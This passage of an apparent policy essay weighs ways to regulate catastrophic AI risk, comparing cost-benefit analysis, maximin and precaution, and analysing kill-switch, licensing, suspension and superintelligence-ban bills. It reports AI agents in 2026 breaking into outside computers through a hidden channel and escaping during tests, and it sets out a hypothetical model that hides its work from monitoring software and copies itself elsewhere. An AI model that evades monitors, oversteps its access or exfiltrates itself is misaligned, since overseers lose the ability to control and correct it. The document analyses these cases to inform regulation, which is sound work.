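They then choose assumptions that count against their case. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Transportation Department's range, and treat the benefit as arriving only after ten years, discounted at 7 percent a year. The programme is still worth $646 billion. Americans alive today would receive about 80 percent of that, or $517 billion, so the programme would pay for itself without counting future generations.

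The weak point is the estimate that the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine 1,000 worlds that fit what we know about ours, and to accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That is plausible, but they did not measure it. If the true reduction were below about 0.06 points, the programme would fail their conservative test. Most of the money would go to biological defences. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, which on the same assumptions would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000.

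Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out future generations. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because so many people would never live. Shulman and Thornley reply that a government acting on this premise would have to impose extreme burdens on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject this. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much and could win voters' support.

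### How far the estimates differ

Shulman and Thornley take their AI figure from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10 percent over the next century. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's potential. Ord multiplied a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by a 20 percent chance that it would end in such a catastrophe.

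Other estimates are lower. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in January 2024, the median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 percent. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting ordinary political and economic events, gave 0.38 percent. These figures all predate the break-ins of 2026. Amodei's one in four is more recent and much higher, but it covers any future in which AI goes very badly.

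The wording of a question can change the answers as much as the choice of expert. Some researchers in the 2024 survey estimated the risk of extinction or disempowerment specifically from humans failing to control AI. Their median was 10 percent, twice the median for AI advances in general, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that legislators should not use estimates of extinction risk from AI. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify an estimate. The first is to count similar past events, but there are none. The second is to calculate the risk from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but AI has no such theory. The third is personal judgement, but nobody can check whether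 a person who forecasts elections well is also good at forecasting extinction.

This is a strong reason not to treat 3 percent as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Even the superforecasters' figure of 0.38 percent would justify a great deal of spending, because removing the whole risk would then be worth about $12.5 trillion to Americans by the standard method.

A legislature also needs to know how much a particular law would reduce the risk, which these surveys don't measure. A law that costs $10 billion pays for itself if it cuts the chance of extinction by 3 in a million. People who agree that the risk is 5 percent can still disagree about whether a reporting duty would cut it by that much, or whether a halt in one country would merely let another take the lead.

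### Expected value and its limits

Cost-benefit analysis is a version of the expected value rule, under which a decision-maker weights every outcome by its probability and picks the action with the best average. The rule works well when the probabilities come from experience. It still gives an exact answer when a probability is a guess, which can make a political judgement look like a calculation.

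The calculation should also include the benefits of AI. If faster medical research would save 10,000 American lives a year, a one-year delay would cost $100 billion in lost lives alone. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues more broadly that regulation would sacrifice definite benefits to prevent a speculative harm. His argument is strong for what AI can already do, but weaker for rules that apply only to a few companies' next training runs, because hospitals could keep using existing models and the benefits of the next ones are also forecasts.

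### Maximin

Under the maximin rule, a regulator picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, generally considers this a terrible way to make policy. Nobody would be allowed to drive if regulators looked only at the worst possible journey. But in *Maximin* (2020) he accepts that the rule can make sense when the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, which economists call Knightian uncertainty.

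He adds that the rule becomes hard to defend if avoiding the danger is very expensive or means giving up enormous gains. New technologies sometimes offer what he calls miracles, which are unlikely but extraordinary benefits.

Kolt adopts a milder version that keeps cost-benefit analysis but gives worst-case outcomes more weight, though he doesn't say how much more. He rejects putting safety above everything else, because restrictions can do harm too. For example, some pandemic lockdowns kept people from getting medical care, and heavy restrictions on AI could slow the development of tools that make it safer.

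In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin don't think an AI calamity is likely, and they think extinction is even less likely, but they still consider maximin appropriate for AI. They would give up very large benefits to avoid extinction, partly because human life is already valuable and people would keep inventing things without extremely capable AI. Waiting also leaves a later generation free to speed up. They cite the 2024 survey as showing that more than half of researchers gave extinction or severe disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance, but the actual share ranged from 38 to 51 percent depending on the question.

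Maximin gives no reason to prefer one policy over another if both could end in extinction. Suppose a government halts AI development, and an engineered virus then kills everyone because the AI that could have designed a vaccine in time does not exist. This is far-fetched, but maximin ignores probabilities, so a far-fetched extinction counts as much as a likely one. Halting AI development therefore has the same worst case as allowing it. Arbel and colleagues reply that a government could relax the rules in an emergency. They acknowledge that this might be too late, but deny that a marginal gain in preparedness could justify having no regulation at all. Their reply is sensible, but calling the gain marginal requires a rough judgement about probability, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

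More usefully, they want rules for AI as a technology, covering design, training and testing, as well as rules for uses such as hiring. Some dangers exist wherever a capable system runs, developers can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and no legislature can write a separate law for each new harm. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, would target uses.

Arbel and colleagues describe a programming error at OpenAI that reversed the sign of the reward while researchers were training a language model on human ratings. The model learned to produce whatever people disliked most, and the staff, who were asleep, noticed only after training had finished. Nobody had used the model for anything, so a law governing how AI is used would not have applied. Arbel and colleagues think such an event should count as a major accident. They want regulators to approve systems in advance, but they say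 they do not want to ban AI research and development.

### The precautionary principle

International environmental law has a rule for uncertain dangers. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. During the climate negotiations of the early 1990s, small island states said they could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

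Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the principle now extends beyond the environment and covers AI. They distinguish three versions, which have very different consequences:

- a permission, under which a state may restrict a product before anyone has proved that it is dangerous;
- a duty, under which a state must take reasonable steps once there are plausible signs of a serious danger;
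- a reversed burden of proof, under which a company may not proceed until it has shown that its product is safe.

The permission has the most legal support. Judges at the World Trade Organization have accepted that a government protecting health may rely in good faith on a minority of respected scientists. A country that restricted dangerous models could cite this precedent if a trading partner complained. The duty has some support from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which in 2011 required states to take precautions when there are plausible indications of risk.

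The reversed burden of proof has the least support. Druzin and colleagues favour it for AI because developers hold most of the evidence, but they admit that it lacks sufficient international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to infer it from a precautionary approach. The burden would also be very hard to meet, because a developer can show that a model passed certain tests but not that it will never do anything catastrophic.

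Critics say the precautionary principle ignores the cost of caution. Sunstein wrote that it threatens to forbid "regulation, inaction, and every step in between", because each carries some risk. Druzin and colleagues answer that the Rio Declaration calls only for cost-effective measures. A measure is cost-effective if it is the cheapest way to reach a goal, whether or not the goal is worth the money. Their reply therefore answers the charge that precaution ignores cost, but it doesn't help a legislature decide how much safety to aim for.

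### Does the right to life already require action?

Druzin and colleagues also claim that human rights law requires states to regulate AI's existential risk now. Their argument starts with the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. Unlike the argument from data protection law, it doesn't depend on personal data.

These treaties bind states, not companies, but they require a state to protect people from private companies, disease and natural disasters, as well as to refrain from killing them. A state can also be responsible for harm abroad that originates on its territory. Druzin and colleagues conclude that a state with AI developers must assess the danger and set up a legal framework to control it.

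The main obstacle is how certain the danger must be. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights required a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life. The risk of extinction from AI would fail that test. Druzin and colleagues rely instead on cases about dangerous activities, such as waste sites and reservoirs, and on a 2018 comment by the UN Human Rights Committee. The committee wrote that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and that a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies.

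These precedents help less than Druzin and colleagues suggest. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip and killed 39 people, two years after an expert report had warned the authorities that this could happen. No government has a comparable report about a particular AI model. Druzin and colleagues also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the committee considered threats from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead but found no violation of the right to life. Australia lost on other grounds.

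Enforcement is also a problem. The United States, where most leading developers are based, ratified the covenant in 1992 but declared that its rights would not be directly enforceable in American courts. European states are subject to a court whose judgments bind them, but few of the largest training runs take place in Europe.

A modest form of the claim is still persuasive. Under the committee's standard, a government would struggle to defend making no attempt to assess warnings from the developers themselves. But states have wide discretion over how to protect life, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation open. Their argument supports a duty to investigate and supervise much better than a duty to prohibit.

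### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want legislators to choose policies that make sense whether or not AI becomes superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they favour resilience (society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm) over nonproliferation (limiting who can build or obtain powerful models). They argue that such limits become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and also concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one company's failure affects everybody. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, drastic measures against superintelligence will have made society needlessly more fragile.

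In case A, a resilient society would screen orders for synthetic DNA, look for new pathogens in sewage and stockpile protective equipment. These measures also work against natural pandemics and against terrorists who never use AI. Shulman and Thornley recommend several of the same measures, although they take extinction risk far more seriously.

The evidence from Case B is mixed. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, so the victim's defences helped somewhat. But Services Australia apparently learned of the Medicare intrusion only from OpenAI.

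Resilience is weakest in case C, because people can recover from a pandemic that kills 1 percent of them but not from extinction. Better defences might stop an escaped system before that point, but how far a legislature can rely on them depends on whether an AI system could become capable enough to overcome all of them at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think this unlikely, because they expect AI to spread slowly and people to keep many ways of controlling it. If they are wrong, a policy of resilience alone would not be enough to prevent extinction.

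Kolt recommends hedging against that error with a portfolio of measures that would not all fail for the same reason. Audits and incident reports both depend on what the developer records, so they could fail together. DNA screening would still work if a developer lied to its auditor.

### What risk regulation leaves out

All these approaches treat the problem as one of risk management, a framework that Kaminski warns has "policy baggage". Regulators who manage risk tend to favour harms they can count and neglect others, such as loss of dignity or autonomy. They also tend to adjust a technology without asking whether to use it at all, a habit the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin calls "techno-correctionist".

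In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2022), Kaminski objects that risk regulation gives the public few chances to take part. She wrote mainly about laws on automated decisions, but her criticism also applies to SB 53, which lets the developer decide whether to accept a risk that everyone else bears too. An expert can estimate the chance of a catastrophe but has no special authority to decide what chance other people should accept.

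### Information duties and bans

The case for a measure depends on its cost as well as the size of the danger. The costs below are illustrative round numbers, and each American life is again valued at $10 million.

| Measure | Assumed cost | Smallest cut in extinction risk that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports from frontier developers | $10 million | 3 in a billion |
| Government testing of frontier models | $1 billion | 3 in 10 million |
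| A halt to frontier training | $1 trillion | 3 in 10,000 |

A halt has to reduce the risk 100,000 times as much as incident reports do to be worth its cost. People whose estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of 100 could therefore still agree on reporting, especially since reports also help with fraud and break-ins.

Information is also valuable because it can change a later decision. Suppose a new model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing extinction and stopping it would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss from extinction is $330 billion, so an official with no further evidence would let the model go ahead. Suppose also that a $1 billion test would catch one dangerous model in ten and wrongly flag one safe model in a hundred. The test would prevent $33 billion of expected loss and cause about $10 billion of false alarms, leaving a gain of about $22 billion after its own cost,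 even though it misses nine in ten dangerous models.

If the chance were one in a billion, the expected loss would be only $3.3 million, and the test would be a waste of money unless it also found more ordinary dangers. So no measure is worthwhile at every probability. But frontier models have already broken into other organisations' computers, and a test that catches this behaviour is useful whatever the chance of extinction.

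Kolt describes several ways to get the information. Officials or contractors can test models themselves, or the law can require developers to audit their systems and disclose the results. The state can also protect and pay whistleblowers. He also suggests experiments, such as offering different rewards for finding flaws, then planting flaws to see whether anyone reports them.

But gathering information can become an excuse for delay. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises a proposal whose milestones included a taxonomy of risks and a blueprint of policy responses. Such goals are easy to agree to but give no way to tell when a government has met them. A legislature can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which test results would lead to which actions. This matters because the test in the example is worth $22 billion only if somebody stops the models that fail it.

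A ban needs stronger evidence. For a single model, that could be a test showing that it reliably helps people make a pathogen or copies itself to outside computers when it gets the chance. A general halt could increase the risk if it only moved the work to a less careful company, so legislators would also have to judge whether developers elsewhere would stop. They cannot work that out from maximin or the precautionary principle.

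## Does extinction risk call for a power to stop AI development?

Suppose a test shows that a new model copies itself to outside computers whenever it can. Someone would need legal authority to stop it, and privacy and fairness laws have never given anyone authority to stop a model because it is dangerous. Since July 2026, members of Congress, Anthropic and California's governor have proposed ways to fill this gap, ranging from a compulsory off switch to prison sentences for building superintelligence.

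### An off switch

The mildest measure requires developers to be able to shut down their own models. SB 1047 would have required this before training began. Newsom vetoed the bill, but in September 2026 he told state agencies to draft new safety rules that would revive the idea, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026).

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in July that would impose a similar duty. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that sell access to such systems and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off one or all of its users, and shut it down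 completely. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. It would also have to consider gentler steps, such as slowing a model or moving its users to an older version, because a sudden shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

An off switch costs little compared with training a model, and it's hard to think of a good reason for a company not to have one. But it works only on computers the company controls, so it can't stop copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

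The bill also lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, or something milder, after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage;
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
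- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens in structured testing. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if it hears nothing within five days, the request is denied. The order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

Under the text, officials could use this power only after an incident, which could fall far short of a catastrophe. A model that pursued an unintended goal without hurting anyone would be enough. Lieu instead describes this power as covering a model "that poses a catastrophic risk".

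The fine for ignoring an order could reach $20 million a day (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A company with revenue of $65 billion a year takes in about $178 million a day, so it could afford the fine and keep a valuable model running. The attorney general could ask a court to enforce the order, but the bill does not provide for prison sentences.

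### Approval before release

Under an approval system, like the American one for new drugs, a company needs an official's permission before it can proceed. A drug company submits its trial results, the Food and Drug Administration decides whether they show that the drug is safe and effective, and the company can challenge a refusal in a federal appeals court.

A proposed ballot initiative in California would create a weaker version of drug law's controls for AI. According to the Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), companies would have to notify a commission of seven experts before expanding a system's capabilities. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office adds that the commission could delay an expansion in limited circumstances. The commission would also certify each company's protection plan every year and could revoke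 the certificate. Unlike a drug company, which has to wait until officials act, an AI company could apparently go ahead if they did nothing.

Requiring approval before release would help in case A, because a terrorist can't use an unreleased model unless he steals it. It would not help in case B, where the agents broke out during a test.

### A licence to train

A company needs a federal licence to build and run a nuclear reactor, and some researchers want a similar rule for frontier models. The best-known argument for it is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of whom worked for companies that would need such a licence. They gave three reasons why ordinary regulation might fail. Models can develop dangerous abilities that their developers didn't expect. Users can get past the safeguards on a released model. And abilities spread quickly, through theft,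 imitation or open release.

They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement that could go as far as requiring a licence to release or even train a model. But they thought licensing was justified only for the most dangerous activities and might be too burdensome for the models of 2023.

There is now more evidence for all three reasons. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised an attack through a hidden channel, which the company did not expect. A partner found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, although Anthropic disputes how much that mattered. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks it entirely possible that China's government is stealing the weights of American models, but he gives no evidence.

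The break-ins also change which kind of licence makes sense. Anderljung and colleagues were mainly concerned with the release of models, but the agents of 2026 escaped during testing, and recursive self-improvement would happen inside the company. A licence required only for release would come too late to prevent either, so supporters of licensing now have to defend requiring one for training or internal use.

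A licence to train a frontier model is hard to design because the model does not exist yet. A nuclear engineer can calculate how a reactor will behave before anyone builds it, but nobody can do this for a frontier model. An official would instead have to judge how well the company isolates its tests, how quickly it notices problems, and what its last model did. The licence could also come in stages, with a halt for tests each time the computing power doubled.

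Neither of the main House bills would license models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would instead license the outside evaluators who judge whether the largest developers reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. It defines that level as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, so two honest evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the developer chooses which one to hire.

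### A power to suspend

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, its strongest provision, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill takes its threshold of 50 people or $1 billion from California and defines an imminent risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires only that a serious risk exist today, even if the disaster might be years away. But a judge might hold that "imminent" means the disaster must be close, in which case the Secretary could seldom stop a training run.

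A suspension would proceed as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary decision. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. The order lasts at most 45 days.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request, and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
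3. The Secretary can then issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a fresh finding.
4. A federal court in Washington can set the final order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

The order also covers modified versions of the model and, normally, later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not escape it by renaming the model. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately disobeyed could face up to 10 years in prison. The threat of prison should matter even to executives whose company can afford the fines.

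*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The bill would let the Commerce Department suspend a model only after persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above California's threshold. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

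Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law, so the court requirement may well survive.

Anthropic has a reason to want that requirement, since the Commerce Department did not go to court before making it withdraw two models. The requirement need not cause much delay, because federal judges can grant temporary orders within hours. The burden of proof is the bigger obstacle, because before a loss of control the department might have nothing to show the judge except strange log entries.

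California's recommendations of 18 November would make that situation easier to deal with. They would let state officials halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would not have to predict how many people would die to act on the second ground. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to block it temporarily. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

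The California governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, and independent testing at every stage from training onwards. To enforce a cap, officials would need to know how much AI development the companies have automated. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The governor's announcement lists SB 813, the bill on private certifiers, among the laws he recently signed, which resolves the conflicting accounts of the bill.

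| Proposal | Who can stop a model? | On what evidence? | At which stage? | What appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Mainly once a model is in use; structured tests don't count | To the Secretary, then a federal appeals court |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Development, release and internal use | A hearing, then a court once the order is final |
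| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe | Release and use | The usual appeal from a judge's order |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Testing would begin with training; the shutdown power covers dangerous models | A court, which can block the order temporarily |

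### Case C under two of the bills

A hypothetical company uses an unreleased model to write code for the model's successor. On 1 March the model begins to hide some of its work from the company's monitoring software. An engineer notices on 10 March but thinks it is a bug. On 20 March the company realises what is happening, and on 1 April the model copies itself to computers elsewhere.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the hiding is a covered incident, so the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt. But the company would have 15 days to report it, until 4 April, and by then the model would have been gone for three days. If the company reported it at once, an order could arrive before the end of March. It is unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models, because it defines a covered company by what it sells but a covered system only by the cost of the computing power. None of the actions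 the bill lists specifically stops a training run.

The answer would also change if the model began to hide its work during a test, because the bill would not cover the incident until the model did something beyond the test. After an escape like the one in the Hugging Face case, officials could argue that testing has to take place in a controlled environment, and that the exclusion ended when the agents got out. The company could reply that the agents were still trying to complete the test.

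The FRONTIER Act could work sooner because the Secretary could act before an incident. The company's evaluator would have access to its records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). If the evaluator recognised the danger on 12 March, it would have to alert the Secretary by 15 March. The Secretary could issue a provisional order the next day, more than two weeks before the escape, and stop both the internal use and the successor's training.

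This depends on having an evaluator inside the company. The bill requires one only if the developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. A laboratory that spent $20 billion but sold nothing would not need one. The Secretary could still suspend its model, but might not hear about the danger in time. Even an evaluator inside the company might mistake the hiding for a bug, as the engineer did.

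If the model instead escaped an hour after it first misbehaved, neither order would come in time. Only precautions already in place could help, such as keeping the model off the internet or testing it at intervals during training. This is the best argument for a licence to train, because officials could require those precautions before training began. People who expect a slower loss of control have less reason to want a licence and more reason to rely on good reporting and a quick suspension.

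### A ban on superintelligence

On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose this. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

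For case C, a ban has the advantage of applying before training starts, but it is hard to tell what the ban forbids. The first part of the definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Axios reports that on the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If it does, the bill might ban a product already on sale.

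The second part covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That is much closer to the danger, but nobody can safely test for this ability in full. The agency would have to infer it from smaller tests, and developers would have to stay well below a threshold that nobody can locate exactly. Sanders and Casar may welcome that effect, but a court will want a clearer threshold before it imprisons an engineer. The summary does not include an appeal procedure.

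The pause has a different weakness. It would end once the agency had its rules in place, so a president who opposed regulation could appoint an agency head to write weak rules quickly. Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

### Agreements between countries

A national ban leaves other countries free to develop superintelligence, so Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek international agreements against it. Any such agreement would need inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had none, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining it.

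In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) described how inspectors could check for forbidden training runs. Advanced chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. The developer would record how it trained the model, and inspectors would repeat parts of the training to verify the record. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. Such a system could reveal a run that was too large, but it would be less useful against a dangerous model that took little computing power to train. Countries would also have to let foreign inspectors near some of their most valuable secrets.

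Enforcement would be even harder. When nuclear inspectors find a violation, their agency can refer it to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Under an AI treaty with the same arrangement, these two countries, which matter most, could each block penalties against themselves. Inspectors could still warn each country early if the other was cheating, which might be enough to make both willing to slow down.

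### Agreements between companies

The companies could also agree among themselves to slow down, which is roughly what Amodei proposed. American antitrust law makes this risky, even if their motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous and said the association should take that argument to Congress.

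A joint slowdown would therefore need an antitrust waiver. The Justice Department can say in advance that it does not intend to sue, but state attorneys general and private claimants could still sue. Congress could pass an exemption that bound all of them. If California ordered the companies to cap recursive self-improvement, they would probably need no waiver, because obeying a state order is not a conspiracy.

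The FTC, which enforces antitrust law with the Justice Department, would have good reason to be suspicious of a request for a waiver, because the leading companies would be asking to stop competing on the quality of their products. They could spend less on research, keep charging for their current models and prevent newer rivals from overtaking them. Congress could reduce this danger by limiting a waiver to specific steps, such as a cap on the size of training runs. It could also require officials to attend the talks, forbid any discussion of prices and make the waiver expire after a year. Even so, a public rule would be safer than a private agreement, because the companies could not rewrite it to suit themselves.

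### Objections to the power

One objection to all these powers is that officials know too little to use them well. The FRONTIER Act and California's plan would both rely on licensed private evaluators, which can pay higher salaries than a government and specialise in the work. Anthropic's draft would only require evaluators to register. According to Stanciuc, Bullock warned that evaluators would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

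Licensing alone would not make evaluators independent. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reports. California's experts suggest that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies, which would remove much of that pressure. The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their evaluators. It would also protect evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the main penalty for bad work would be losing the licence. Officials would still need experts of their own to judge the evaluators. Wiblin expects a federal centre to do this, and he wants Congress to fund it through a bill the president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill.

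Another worry is that licences would entrench the largest companies, a danger Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged. The danger is real, because an application that costs $20 million is trivial for OpenAI but might bankrupt a new company. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by placing the heaviest duties on the biggest developers. It also lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. This protects small companies, but as training becomes more efficient, more dangerous models will fall below the thresholds. A suspension power does less to entrench the leaders, since it will usually be used against whoever has the most capable model.

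Opponents also argue that development would move abroad. A company can't move quickly if its data centres, staff and customers are in the United States, and the FRONTIER Act's orders would also bind the company's affiliates. Foreign rivals are a more serious concern. A 90-day suspension would shorten an American company's lead by about three months, and a permanent ban would eventually erase it unless other countries joined in. But if Wiblin is right about theft, racing ahead also helps China, because the Chinese government can copy each stronger American model.

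The danger of abuse is the hardest objection to answer, because the Fable order gave critics a recent example. The FRONTIER Act would correct much of what went wrong then. The Secretary would have to state the reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it, tell Congress within three days, and publish every final order. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But the government could get around that limit by giving a different reason for a restriction, such as a flaw too small to cause a catastrophe.

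Provisional orders are the weak point. The Secretary need not publish them and can choose the officer who runs the hearing. No court can review a provisional order until a final order replaces it, so one that the Secretary let expire after 45 days might never reach a judge. The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. On a strict reading, that exception would not help a company that claimed a particular order was punishment for its political views. A federal judge found in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in that way. California's plan handles this better, because the order takes effect at once and the developer can go straight to court.

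### After the November elections

None of the federal bills has become law. The FRONTIER Act was still in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and neither it nor the AI Kill Switch Act is known to have come to a vote. If the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in early January, their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office described the superintelligence ban as "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and WLRN still listed it as not formally introduced in mid-September. Anthropic's proposal was still a private draft in early November, according to Baker Botts.

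Wiblin, who campaigns for stronger rules, counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the new Senate. If all of them supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a Trump veto, it would need 11 Republican senators and 40 Republicans in the House. Wiblin sees signs that kill switches might win that many votes but doubts that anything strong enough to slow the AI race would.

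California could move faster. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom's administration has drafted a bill, and that on 23 November he asked legislators to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly in January if they miss the deadline, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

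Wiblin expects that Congress will pass stronger rules only after another shock at least as big as the Hugging Face attack. By then, he thinks, the public may want to punish AI companies, and many legislators will know little about the subject. In those conditions, Congress might well pass a suspension power without hearings, time limits or appeals. Lieu defends his own bill with a similar argument: "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure."

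## Does the catastrophic framing weaken protection against present harms?

The kill-switch bills in Congress compete for legislators' time with rules on hiring software, credit scoring and faked nude pictures. Since 2023, critics have accused people who warn of extinction of making such present harms harder to deal with. The accusation combines three claims, and each needs different evidence:

- warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that people already suffer;
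- companies use talk of safety to avoid binding rules;
- new laws on catastrophic risk displace older protections.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

A month after the extinction statement of May 2023, *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar argument in *Scientific American*. Their worry that talk of doomsday distracts from present harms is reasonable, because newspapers and parliaments can only deal with so many subjects at once.

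Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, or how serious they would be.

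The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of the immediate harms mostly rose slightly, when they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

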